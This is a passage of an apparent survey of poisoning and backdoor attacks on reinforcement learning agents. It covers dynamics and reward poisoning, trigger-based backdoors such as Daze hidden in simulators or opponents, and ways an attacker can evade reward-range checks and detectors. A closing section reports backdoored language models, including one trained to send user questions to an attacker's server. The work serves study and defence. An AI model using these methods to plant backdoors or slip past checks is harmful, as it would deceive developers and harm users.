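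Rakhsha and colleagues construct a dynamics attack by finding the state with the lowest value under the target policy and making unwanted actions more likely to lead there. They prove that this works if the unwanted action, once altered to lead almost always to that state, is worse than the target's action by at least ε(1 + D), where D is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the target policy. The required gap grows with D because an agent that takes longer to return to a state makes its mistake there less often, so each mistake must be worse to keep the average margin at ε.

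One experiment tested both reward poisoning and dynamics poisoning on a row of four states, where the agent moves left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent to a random state. The attacker's target policy was always to move right, and it had to outperform other policies by a set margin. Reward poisoning worked at every margin tested, from 0 to 1, though larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. Dynamics poisoning was impossible above a margin of 0.85.

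### How much an attack costs

A defender would like to know the size below which no attack can succeed. For attacks on rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful attack. If we measure size by the largest change to any single reward, the upper bound is the largest reduction that the formula above gives. The lower bound is that number multiplied by α/2, where α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. In the four-state environment, only the random moves overlap, so α is 0.1 and the upper bound is 20 times the lower bound. If the largest reduction were 4, the smallest successful attack would have a size between 0.2 and 4.

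The lower bound for dynamics poisoning is even weaker. It contains a factor δ, the minimum fraction of its original value that each transition probability must keep, and the experiments used a δ of 0.0001. A bound that small rules out almost no attacks, so a defender can't use it to show that an environment is safe.

An attacker who can change both rewards and dynamics can do better than one who can change only one of them. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the extended version of the same work, shows how to divide the changes between the two. Lowering a reward by one unit lowers the action's Q-value by one. Moving a small probability x from a good next state to the worst one lowers the Q-value by γx times the difference between the two states' values. The attacker therefore starts with transitions where this difference is large, then changes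 rewards to get the rest of the reduction. In the tests, a unit of reward change was weighted three times as heavily as a unit of probability change, and the total weighted change could be much smaller for the joint attack than for either attack alone.

The same paper measured how long it takes to calculate an attack.

| What the attacker may change | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
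| Dynamics only | 3.09 s | 127 s |
| Both | 8.35 s | 273 s |
| Both, but only for actions outside the target policy | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

Changing the dynamics also changes how often each policy visits each state. The attacker's problem then contains products of unknowns, so in general the attacker can solve it only approximately. This difficulty goes away if the attack doesn't change the effects of the target policy's actions, because the values and travel times under that policy are then known in advance.

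### Poisoning an agent while it learns

In the attacks described so far, the attacker alters the environment once, before the agent computes its policy. Rakhsha and colleagues also consider an agent that learns step by step. At each step, the attacker replaces the true reward and next state with ones drawn from the poisoned environment, so the agent learns as if it were acting in that environment.

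The cheapest change in a one-off attack can be expensive here. If it alters what happens after the target's own actions, the attacker has to keep interfering at every step, even when the agent already does what they want. It is better to tamper only with the other actions, even if each change has to be larger. The attacker then pays only when the agent strays from the target policy. For an agent that maximizes average reward, the expected number of such steps is at most

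(regret + a constant) / ε,

where the regret is measured in the poisoned environment. A larger margin therefore brings the agent into line sooner. So does a better learning algorithm, because it has lower regret. An agent that learns quickly is cheaper to poison.

This held in simulations with four and nine states. The attacker's average cost kept falling for a learner called UCRL, which explores less as it becomes more certain. It levelled off for Q-learning with a constant rate of exploration, because that learner keeps trying actions the attacker must pay to discourage. Similarly, if the robot never stops exploring, it still crosses the bridge about once in 20 trips. The toll collector pays 0.4 for each crossing, so the average cost stays at about 0.02 per trip instead of falling to zero.

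Once the agent has settled on the target policy, the operator has little evidence of tampering, because nearly all the agent's transitions come from the true dynamics. The false ones occur on its rare trips over the bridge.

### An attacker that learns

Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker calculates the poisoned environment from a complete description of the original. The attacker in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* is a reinforcement learning agent that learns by trial and error which changes to make at each stage of the victim's learning. It observes the victim's current policy and all the changes made so far, then changes the environment again. The environment stays fixed for a set number of steps while the victim updates its policy in the ordinary way, and then the attacker makes another change.

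In the attack by Xu and colleagues, the attacker tries to minimize a single quantity, the divergence rate, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of p(i) · log(p(i)/q(i)) over all outcomes i, and it is zero only if p and q are identical. The attacker compares the altered environment and the victim's current policy with what it wants, which is the natural environment and the target policy. It calculates the divergence for each state and action, then averages the results, weighted by how often the victim encounters each one.

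Each step combines a transition probability with an action probability. The logarithm turns their product into a sum, so the cost has one part for changes to the environment and another for the victim's distance from the target. On the bridge, lowering p from 0.95 to 0.75 gives

0.75 · ln(0.75/0.95) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ 0.23

for each crossing. A robot that no longer crosses adds nothing to this part of the cost, however loose the planks are. The measure therefore tolerates large changes in places the victim has stopped visiting.

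The test environment was a grid of cells at different heights, simulating rough terrain. The victim's chance of reaching a neighbouring cell depended on the difference in height, and it lost 1 point for each step. The attacker changed the heights so that the victim would follow a chosen route to the goal instead of the best one. Xu and colleagues measured success as the share of states on that route in which the victim took the action the attacker wanted.

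By the end of the victim's training, the terrain attack had reached 95%, compared with 40% for an existing method of poisoning rewards. A stronger version of that method reached only 85%, even though it could also freeze the victim's Q-values in states where it had already succeeded. In theory, an attacker who can choose rewards freely can always succeed, so the 40% reflects how far one trained attacker got in the available time and isn't evidence that terrain is inherently a better target than rewards.

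A second grid had two goals. The victim would normally go to the nearer one, and the attacker wanted it to go to the other. The attack succeeded in 94% of the target states, but even the smallest change an attacker can find may be large enough to notice. In some places, the probability that a move left the victim where it was rose by 0.793, a change of about 1.6 out of a possible 2 by Rakhsha and colleagues' measure.

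### Attacking an unfamiliar agent

An attacker may not know how the victim learns. Xu and colleagues trained the attacker on a proxy victim, then used the resulting strategy on victims with different learning algorithms. They reasoned that the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm affects only how efficiently an agent finds it, so an environment that misleads one competent learner should also mislead another.

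Xu and colleagues trained three strategies, each on a different proxy. The proxies used Q-learning, Sarsa (a close relative of Q-learning) and Monte Carlo learning, which updates its estimates only at the end of an episode. Each strategy exceeded 80% success on all three kinds of victim within 3,000 steps. The strategy trained on the Q-learning proxy transferred best, and the one trained on the Monte Carlo proxy transferred worst. They attribute this partly to exploration, since a proxy that tries more actions exposes the attacker to more of the situations it will meet later.

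In these tests, the attacker could still read the victim's policy. In another test, it had to infer the policy from records of the victim's states and actions, and it eventually did as well but took longer. In all cases, the attacker knew the dynamics of the grid.

*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) also drops that assumption. A neural network called an encoder compresses the victim's recent behaviour into a short list of numbers. Two other networks use that list to predict the victim's next action and the environment's next state, so the encoder has to capture both the policy and the dynamics. The attacker measures its progress by how closely the victim's list matches the one for the target behaviour. A separate term in the attacker's objective penalises the total change to the environment, because the encoder registers only changes that have affected the victim.

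In the rough-terrain grid, this attack did about as well as the earlier one. Putting more weight on the separate term made the attack subtler but slower to learn. A successful attack changed the terrain by 54% on the paper's normalized scale when the term had no weight, and by 40% when it had half the total weight. The attacker needed 300 practice episodes to learn a strategy when the term had a tenth of the weight, and 800 when it had half.

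Xu and colleagues then moved to LunarLander, a simulation in which a spaceship has to land between two flags. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so unlike a grid, it has too many states to list. The attacker changed the strength and direction of the wind every 80 episodes. Its goal was to make the spaceship hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. A victim using deep Q-learning, which stores Q-values in a neural network, learned to hover within two rounds of changes, or 160 episodes. A victim using PPO took three rounds. Both kept hovering when tested without the attacker's wind.

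The strategies also worked on algorithms that were not used to train them. Policy-gradient victims, which updated their policies more slowly, needed ten rounds. This transfer matters because the argument for it assumes that learners find the best policy, and agents with neural networks often don't.

The attack counted as successful when the victim's behaviour reached 90% similarity to the target, as measured by the attacker's own encoder. If the encoder missed a difference between them, the result would overstate the attack's success. Xu and colleagues checked for this by comparing 500 trajectories from the poisoned and desired policies, and the two sets overlapped. But that comparison also used the encoder, so measuring hovering time would have provided better evidence.

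### Poisoning the data instead of the environment

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, object that *Spiking Pitch Black* offers no workable way to change the environment's settings. Wind, for example, is easy to change in a simulator but hard to change outdoors. Their attacker instead sits between the environment and the agent and alters the recorded reward and next state, which has the same effect on a learning agent as a poisoned environment.

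The attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities, only which next states are possible after each action. With probability δ, which here means the intensity of the attack, it replaces the true next state with a random one from that list. The agent therefore experiences

(1 − δ) × the true probabilities + δ × equal probabilities for all possible next states.

As data come in, the attacker adjusts δ and the false rewards together.

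If the attacker replaces the outcome of a fraction δ of crossings with a coin toss, the apparent crossing probability becomes 0.95(1 − δ) + 0.5δ. To bring it down to 0.75, the attacker would have to replace about 44% of the outcomes and change the recorded rewards to match. This method could never make p look lower than 0.5, so it gives less control than loosening the planks.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on one small maze, with five repetitions. The victim learned to go down from its starting square instead of right, with the intended margin of 1. But at every round of learning, it received a fresh transition for every state and action. A real robot gets its experience in sequence, so if a false record puts it in the river and the next record starts on the far bank, a simple check of the log would reveal the contradiction. Li and colleagues also leave open whether their algorithm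 always converges.

### Poisoning through other agents

An attacker who controls another agent can also change the victim's dynamics, as the second robot does by shaking the bridge. Mohammadi and colleagues studied an attacker who changes a peer's policy during training while keeping it as close as possible to the peer's normal behavior.

A small game shows the limits of steering a victim through a peer's actions. The victim gets 1 point if it chooses the same action as its peer, a or b, nothing for a mismatch, and r points for doing nothing. The peer normally chooses a, so the victim learns to choose a too. The attacker controls the peer and wants the victim to do nothing. The peer's best strategy is to choose a or b at random with equal odds, which lowers the victim's expected reward for either action to 0.5. The attack is therefore impossible unless r is at least 0.5 + ε, where ε is the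 margin by which doing nothing must beat the other actions. An attacker who could change rewards would raise r to 1 + ε.

In larger environments, deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large class of other search problems. This result offers a defender little protection because it concerns only the worst case. Mohammadi and colleagues' algorithms found attacks in several simulations, including a warehouse where the victim ordered stock and the attacker controlled demand. Attacks became harder when the attacker controlled only part of the peer's behaviour.

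One altered environment can also affect a whole group of learners. Wu and colleagues describe Collective Environment Poisoning, a method by Bector and colleagues for attacking multi-agent systems during training. Wu and colleagues also describe an attack on federated reinforcement learning, in which agents train separately and a server combines what they have learned. The attacker corrupts the shared policy by tampering with the data of the agents it controls. In the thesis *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu (2023) reports that the transferable attack works on a population of agents and also proposes a way to restore poisoned policies.

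### From small grids to larger systems

Xu and colleagues called their own grid tests "quite simplistic", and Rakhsha and colleagues left large and continuous environments to future work. The basic mechanism should carry over to more complex environments, because any agent that learns from experience adapts to the environment it experiences. The LunarLander results support this for neural networks in a simple physical simulation. However, calculating the smallest change requires a list of all states and the exact probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has for a robot with a camera.

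Attackers that learn avoid this requirement but need a lot of practice. In *Spiking Pitch Black*, training the attacker for a 36-cell grid took 83,066 seconds (about 23 hours) on one graphics processor, while using the finished strategy took 30 seconds. Practice runs for hundreds of episodes, and the victim starts from scratch in each one. If a single training run of the victim takes days, practice requires a very large amount of computing time unless a small proxy is enough.

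Attackers also tend to have coarser controls in large simulators. In the grid, the attacker could raise or lower individual cells, but a setting such as wind or gravity affects every state at once. A change that discourages one action may therefore also spoil the behaviour the attacker wants. Some target policies may be impossible to reach with such settings, however much the attacker practises.

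Attackers can also target agents that plan ahead. These agents learn a model of their environment, often called a world model, and use it to predict the results of their actions. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who can influence only the data from which the agent learns this model. Small errors in the predicted transitions then build up over a plan.

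*Spiking Pitch Black* assumes that the victim is unaware of the attack and keeps training normally while the wind changes. This is the hardest assumption to carry over. An operator who tested the finished policy in a clean copy of LunarLander would see that the spaceship never lands, because a policy poisoned this way, unlike one with a backdoor, misbehaves in ordinary tests. The toll collector's attack is harder to catch because the robot still arrives safely every time, and the operator has to know that the bridge would have been better to notice anything wrong.

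## Checking a simulator for hidden triggers

A clean test can reveal that a policy never lands its spaceship, but a policy with a backdoor would pass that test. Rathbun and colleagues built an attack called Daze into a simulator without access to the rewards. Whenever the trigger is in view, Daze leaves the agent worse off if it takes any action except the one the attacker chose.

### How the attack works

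In a small share of training steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns to the agent. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. Instead, it returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.

If the agent responds to the trigger with anything but the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. The rewards still reflect what happens in the simulation, and random actions usually turn out badly, so the agent loses reward. Over many repetitions, it learns that the target action is the best response to the trigger.

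In the bridge example, the toll collector could use a red ribbon as the trigger and the detour as the target action. Without a ribbon, the robot learns as usual that the bridge is worth 9 and the detour 6. If the robot sees a ribbon and chooses the detour, the simulator lets it choose again, so it can cross the bridge and still get 9. If it chooses the bridge, the simulator picks a route at random, which is worth 7.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to choose the detour whenever it sees a ribbon. After deployment, nothing intercepts that choice, so the toll collector can send the robot on the detour at any time by hanging up a ribbon.

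The target action can even be disastrous, because the simulator never carries it out in response to the trigger, so the agent never experiences its consequences in training. A robot could learn to walk into a river this way.

### What the theorems guarantee

Daze works only if random actions are worse than what the agent has learned to do. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if its value in every state is higher than the average value of a uniformly random action. They assume that for every policy that isn't reasonable, some reasonable policy is better in every state.

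If the crossing probability were 0.8, the two routes would be equally good and a random choice would be no worse, so the robot would have no reason to respond to the ribbon. Rathbun and colleagues argue that such ties rarely protect an agent in longer tasks, because several random actions in a row will probably lead to a state where the choice matters.

Under this assumption, they prove that any policy that is optimal in the malicious simulator always takes the target action when it sees the trigger, and is also optimal in the original environment when there is no trigger. A better learning algorithm therefore only helps the attacker, as with environment poisoning.

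The theorems don't guarantee success against a real agent, because training a neural network doesn't always produce an optimal policy. They also assume that the trigger never occurs naturally.

### Results in simulation and on robots

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze mainly on agents trained with PPO, with five training runs per task. In four Atari games, the trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen. In three MuJoCo tasks, which involve controlling simulated joints, the trigger was an artificial signal added to the agent's input. The last two tasks in the table are simulations of real robots. "Normal return" is the agent's total reward per episode when there is no trigger.

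| Task | Success rate | Steps with trigger | Steps with random actions | Normal return with backdoor | Normal return without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.12% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.23% | 479.8 | 380.4 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.18% | 591.8 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 0.3% | 0.19% | 465.6 | 476.5 |
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1% | 2.0% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
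| Hopper | 94.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 1% | 0.19% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 1% | 2.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 1% | 1.7% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

Agents with the backdoor scored higher than clean agents on four tasks and lower on five. The largest drop was 11%, on the Waiter task, where scores varied by more than that. These scores alone would give a buyer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

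The length of the punishment, a stretch of random actions, mattered more than how often the trigger appeared. In a separate test on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, Rathbun and colleagues cut these stretches to an eighth of their length, and the success rate fell from 92% to 40%. Showing the trigger twice as often lowered it only to 86%. Daze also worked on other learning algorithms, though less reliably on deep Q-learning, where its success rate in Breakout was 74% at the usual trigger frequency.

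In the Intersection task, a small wheeled robot must let another robot pass before crossing. In the Waiter task, a larger wheeled robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. Rathbun and colleagues trained policies for both tasks in simulation and then ran them on real robots, using a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling as the trigger. Both robots completed their tasks without the foam, but when it was present, the Intersection robot drove into the other robot, and the Waiter robot spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

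The success rates in the table come from simulation. The evidence from the real robots consists of videos and plots of their speeds, which show that a backdoor can still work after the policy is moved to a physical robot, but not how often. The researchers also made the real rooms closely resemble the simulated ones, which probably helped.

### Earlier attacks through the rewards

Earlier backdoor attacks had to change the agent's rewards or at least read them. TrojDRL, published in 2019, gives the agent a fixed bonus for taking the target action when the trigger is present and a fixed penalty for taking any other action. The fixed bonus is sometimes too small. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives an example in which the target action ends the task with no reward, while the alternative earns 1 point per step forever.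 At a discount factor of 0.99, the alternative is worth 99, so the false rewards have to make up that difference in a task where no real reward exceeds 1.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea solved this problem in *SleeperNets* by waiting until the agent had finished an episode and then calculating a suitable false reward for each state. Their attacker needs control over the victim's training process, for example through a compromised server.

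A simple check for rewards outside the natural range catches false rewards of this size without false alarms. In Q*bert, where real rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. A later attack, Q-Incept, evades the check by keeping its rewards within the range. It alters the agent's stored experience so that the target action seems to have caused the good results of other actions, but it still has to read the rewards to find those results.

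Checking the rewards doesn't help against Daze, because the rewards are correct, but the attacker has to interfere more often. SleeperNets, by comparison, worked in its own tests with triggers on fewer than 0.05% of steps, a sixth of the lowest rate in the table.

On Atari, Daze came within about 2.5 percentage points of the best attacks with access to rewards. On the MuJoCo tasks, it did far better than TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which never exceeded 66%. But those two attacks were designed for tasks with a short list of possible actions, and Rathbun and colleagues adapted them for continuous control themselves. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker with access to rewards could achieve on continuous control tasks.

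Simulators may also come with ready-made opponents for the agent to train against. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor through an opponent that made only legal moves. Occasionally, the opponent stood still for four steps as a trigger. If the agent responded with the moves the attacker wanted, the opponent lost on purpose. In a boxing game, the trigger later worked 91% of the time on PPO agents with a built-in memory and 35% of the time on those that saw only the last ten frames.

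Further training against normal opponents removed little of the backdoor. In another game, 128,000 extra steps lowered the trigger's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%. A buyer should therefore vet the opponents as carefully as the simulator, and not count on clean training to remove a backdoor.

### Why test scores reveal so little

An ordinary test measures the agent's performance without the trigger, and the attacker has taken care to preserve that performance. Testing in the malicious simulator is even less informative, because if the trigger appears there, the simulator doesn't carry out the target action and the agent's score stays high.

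In an independent environment, the target action would do visible harm, but the buyer would have to guess the trigger. Even if the buyer knew that the trigger was a black-and-white patch of 6 × 6 squares in the top left corner of the screen, there would be 2^36 possible patterns, or about 69 billion, although patterns similar to the right one might also work.

Most tools for detecting backdoors need clean data for comparison. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for steps where an agent's behaviour differs from its behaviour in a clean environment. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for shifts in the agent's action probabilities relative to clean runs. Neither team tested its method on Daze, and a buyer whose only simulator is malicious has no clean runs to use.

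*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a search for sequences of an opponent's actions that make a suspect policy score badly. Such a search would fail in a simulator with Daze, where responding to the trigger does not lower the agent's score. All three methods would need an independent simulator.

### Checks a buyer can make

Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because buyers can inspect their code. They did not test how well inspection works. They also did not test three other checks: comparing requested and executed actions, replaying actions in a second simulator, and training in two simulators. The argument for these checks is based on reasoning about how the attack works.

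A buyer can find out who wrote the simulator, build it from the published source code and confirm that a cloud provider is running the same version. A reviewer can then look for code that alters the agent's actions or observations. Such code is often legitimate, because developers commonly randomize a simulator's appearance and physics to help policies cope with the real world (domain randomization). Rathbun and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide both the trigger and the random actions among these variations. A reviewer should therefore look for code that checks whether the agent chose one particular action, since Daze requires this check and ordinary randomization does not need it.

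**Requested and executed actions.** The buyer's own code can record which actions the agent requests. A malicious simulator can misreport which actions it executed, so the buyer has to infer them from the robot's movement. If the agent requested that both wheels go forward and the robot turned on the spot, something replaced the command.

Daze should leave plenty of evidence. The Hopper agents trained for 2 million steps, so random actions on 0.3% of them amount to about 6,000 steps. The random actions become rarer as the agent learns to take the target action, but each time it takes that action in response to the trigger, the simulator returns the same state again and the robot freezes for one step in mid-movement. These events are hard to tell apart from deliberate randomization. Switching the randomization off would make them easier to see, unless the developer has programmed the attack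 to switch off with it.

The buyer can set a simulator from another developer to a logged state, apply the logged action and compare the result with the next state in the log. Restarting from the log at every step keeps small differences in physics from building up along the trajectory. Over one step, two good simulators should nearly agree, but if the original simulator replaced the action, the difference should be much larger.

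Replay is probably the hardest of these checks to evade. An attacker can disguise the trigger, but the punishment in Daze always breaks the link between the agent's actions and their results. However, replay requires the full physical state, which camera images alone don't provide, and two simulators that share code may also share the backdoor.

Alternating training between a malicious simulator and a clean one probably wouldn't prevent the backdoor. The agent never sees the trigger in the clean simulator, so it can't learn a different response to it there. Spending half the training in the clean simulator would lower the trigger's frequency from 1% of steps to 0.5%, and Daze still succeeded 94% of the time on Hopper at that frequency.

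It would be more useful to train a separate policy in each simulator and give both policies the observations logged from the suspect simulator. Some of those observations contain the trigger, even if the buyer doesn't know which. The two policies will often disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, but a group of similar observations on which one policy always picks the same odd action would be worth investigating. This check requires a second training run, and it may miss a backdoor if the clean policy also reacts strangely to the unfamiliar trigger.

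### Backdoors in language models

Correct rewards do not protect language models from backdoors either. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers, for example to maths problems, and rewards the correct ones. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, did not change the checking program but added 200 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave harmful responses 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 9% to 25% for the original models. On ordinary tasks, the poisoned models scored about the same as models trained on clean data. Existing defences reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average.

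Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor planted earlier in training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on data that included examples of passing the user's question to an attacker's server. Afterwards, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. The server gave correct answers, so using it earned more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of questions used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on new ones. Reinforcement learning did not strengthen a weaker version of the planted behaviour.

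A test before reinforcement learning would probably have missed the backdoor, so developers need to test again afterwards and know what to look for. When Lai and colleagues used a language model to audit a sample of the training records, only one of the 22 records it flagged was a real case. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the calls to the server.

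## Finding the stages of training at which tampering does lasting harm

An attacker who can alter a training environment only briefly has to choose when to do it. Early in training, an agent has learned little, so a few false experiences can sway it, but it has the rest of training to correct the mistake. Later, it has less time to correct the mistake, but each false experience changes the agent less because engineers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. They usually reduce exploration too, and an agent that rarely tries other actions may never find out that its environment is back to normal.

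### How long the damage lasts on the bridge

Suppose the robot has learned that the bridge is worth 9 and, as before, moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward (a learning rate of 0.1). To keep the arithmetic simple, let every crossing bring its expected reward instead of 10 or −10. The toll collector loosens the planks, so that a crossing now brings 4. After n tampered crossings, the estimate is

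4 + 5 × 0.9^n.

After nine crossings, the estimate is 5.94. The detour is worth 6, so the robot switches. If the toll collector then repairs the planks, a single crossing raises the estimate to 6.24 and the robot goes back to the bridge. But it makes that crossing only when it explores, which takes about 20 trips on average if 5% of its choices are exploratory crossings, and about 1,000 if only 0.1% are.

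At a learning rate of 0.01, the toll collector needs 92 tampered crossings to make the robot switch. One clean crossing is still enough to reverse the switch, because the estimate has only just fallen below 6.

The damage lasts longer if the planks stay loose after the switch, because each exploratory crossing then pushes the estimate closer to 4. Starting from 4, the robot needs five clean crossings to bring the estimate back above 6 at a learning rate of 0.1, and 51 at a learning rate of 0.01.

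| Learning rate | Exploratory crossings | Tampered crossings before the switch | Average trips to recover, short attack | Average trips to recover, long attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% of trips | 9 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% of trips | 9 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 5% of trips | 92 | 20 | 1,020 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% of trips | 92 | 1,000 | 51,000 |

A low learning rate therefore protects the robot against a short attack but slows its recovery from a long one. Less exploration only makes recovery slower.

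If the engineers freeze the policy before the robot has recovered, the damage is permanent. The robot needs 59 clean trips at the higher exploration rate, or 2,995 at the lower one, to have a 95% chance of making at least one exploratory crossing before the freeze. Tampering with the bridge is therefore most dangerous at the end of training, as long as the attacker has access for long enough to overcome the lower learning rate.

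The spacing of the tampering matters as well as the amount. If the toll collector loosens the planks for every second crossing, the estimate settles between 6.4 and 6.6, and the robot never switches. Nine tampered crossings in a row make it switch, and with 0.1% exploration it then stays on the detour for about 1,000 trips. When it returns to the bridge, its estimate is so close to 6 that one or two more tampered crossings send it back to the detour. A toll collector who watches the robot could keep it on the detour almost all the time while rarely touching the planks.

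Clean training repairs only the behaviour it exercises. However many times the robot took the detour, its estimate of the bridge would not change. This may also be why clean training removed so little of the backdoor that Liu and colleagues planted through an opponent.

### Early data and the primacy bias

The robot on the bridge stores one number per route, and clean crossings can always correct it. Neural networks may not recover so easily. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how agents tend to overfit their first experiences, fitting them so closely that later learning suffers.

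Replay buffers contribute to this bias because early experience stays available for longer. Suppose an agent stores every step and, at each new step, learns from one past step chosen at random. When the buffer holds t steps, each has a 1/t chance of being chosen, so over a run of T steps, the agent reuses step i about ln(T/i) times. In a run of a million steps, it reuses step 1,000 about 6.9 times and step 500,000 about 0.7 times. A false record from early in training therefore has roughly ten times as many chances to influence the network as one from the middle.

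Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case with the SAC algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

No practical system would train this way, but an agent also performed poorly on the same task in a milder version, with nine updates per step instead of the usual one. A new agent with fresh networks and the same settings quickly approached the best possible performance when given the failing agent's replay buffer. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could no longer learn from them.

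One remedy for the primacy bias is to reset some or all of an agent's network layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656. Not every task benefited. A two-legged runner learned reliably without resets, so the bias seems to depend on the task as well as the algorithm.

These experiments had no attacker, and the early data were genuine. They show that early training can do lasting harm to a network, but not how much of that harm an attacker could cause by altering the environment. An attacker usually can't choose how many updates the agent makes. The risk is probably greatest for agents that reuse each experience many times, since they depend most on their first data.

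Resets also have a weakness against tampering, because the agent recovers quickly after a reset by relearning from its buffer, including any false records in it. Emptying the buffer at each reset would remove them, but Nikishin and colleagues found that this badly hurt performance. A shorter buffer is a compromise, since false records from early in training would eventually drop out. One of their agents, which learned from images, kept only its latest 100,000 steps, and resets still improved its performance.

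### Observation attacks near the end of training

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, began observation attacks on deep Q-learning agents once their performance on the Atari games Breakout and Pong had roughly levelled off. The attacker knew the agent's network and calculated each tiny change to the game's pixels to make the agent choose a wrong action. The agents kept training throughout the attacks.

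The attacker altered each observation with a fixed probability. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents' scores fell and then recovered, even though the attack continued. At 0.8 and 1.0, the agents did not recover before the experiment ended. When the researchers later tested the policies without an attack, those from the 0.2 and 0.4 attacks performed almost as well as the original policy, while those from the 0.8 and 1.0 attacks did far worse.

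Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the replay buffer contains enough altered observations for the agent to learn how to handle them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because stronger attacks fill the buffer with altered observations sooner, yet the agents under those attacks failed to recover. Another possibility is that agents under the weaker attacks still saw mostly genuine images, which let them keep a working policy while they adapted.

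How an agent explored also affected its recovery. Some agents explored by occasionally taking random actions, and others by adding noise to the network's weights. At the two lower probabilities, agents that took random actions lost less of their score, but those with noisy weights began to recover sooner.

The experiment is sometimes relevant to intermittent tampering, but it has little relevance to early and late tampering. All the attacks began near the end of learning and none stopped, so the results don't show whether clean data would have repaired the damage. The altered observations were also scattered at random. On the bridge, scattered tampering can fail where a concentrated burst succeeds, so an attacker who altered 40% of the observations in a few long bursts might have done more harm.

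### Reward attacks that choose their moments

An attacker who can see what the agent has learned so far can decide at each step whether tampering is worthwhile. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compared such adaptive attacks with fixed ones, which always make the same change to the reward for a given action in a given state. The agent used Q-learning on a short row of states, and the attacker was present from the agent's first step.

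In a row of five states, a hand-designed adaptive attack needed an average of 30.4 steps to impose the target policy, and a fixed attack needed 9,430. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of good timing, because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the fixed attacker by only 0.2. In a fairer test, both could change rewards by up to 2. As the row grew from 3 to 12 states, the fixed attack's time grew exponentially, while the adaptive attack's time grew in proportion to the number of states.

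The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from exploration. A fixed attack can change the victim's behaviour in a target state only once the victim happens to reach that state. An adaptive attack uses temporary rewards to lead the victim there. It starts with the most distant target state and moves to the next once the victim prefers the desired action, while preserving the preferences the victim has already learned in earlier target states.

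Timing helped less when the attacker could make only small changes. With a limit of 0.1 per reward, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. Zhang and colleagues also prove that below a certain limit, no timing works. If the attacker can change each reward by less than

(1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-values in any state) / 2,

the victim eventually learns the correct policy whatever the attacker does. On the bridge, the gap is 3 and there are no later steps to discount, so the limit is 1.5. A smaller change could lower the bridge's value to just above 7.5 and raise the detour's to just below 7.5, but it could not reverse their order.

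This guarantee assumes that the victim keeps trying every action and that its learning rate shrinks suitably. It also applies only in the long run, so it does not cover a policy that engineers freeze after a fixed number of steps. The limit can also be very low. In the five-state example, it was 0.0069, when every move reduced the victim's reward by 0.1.

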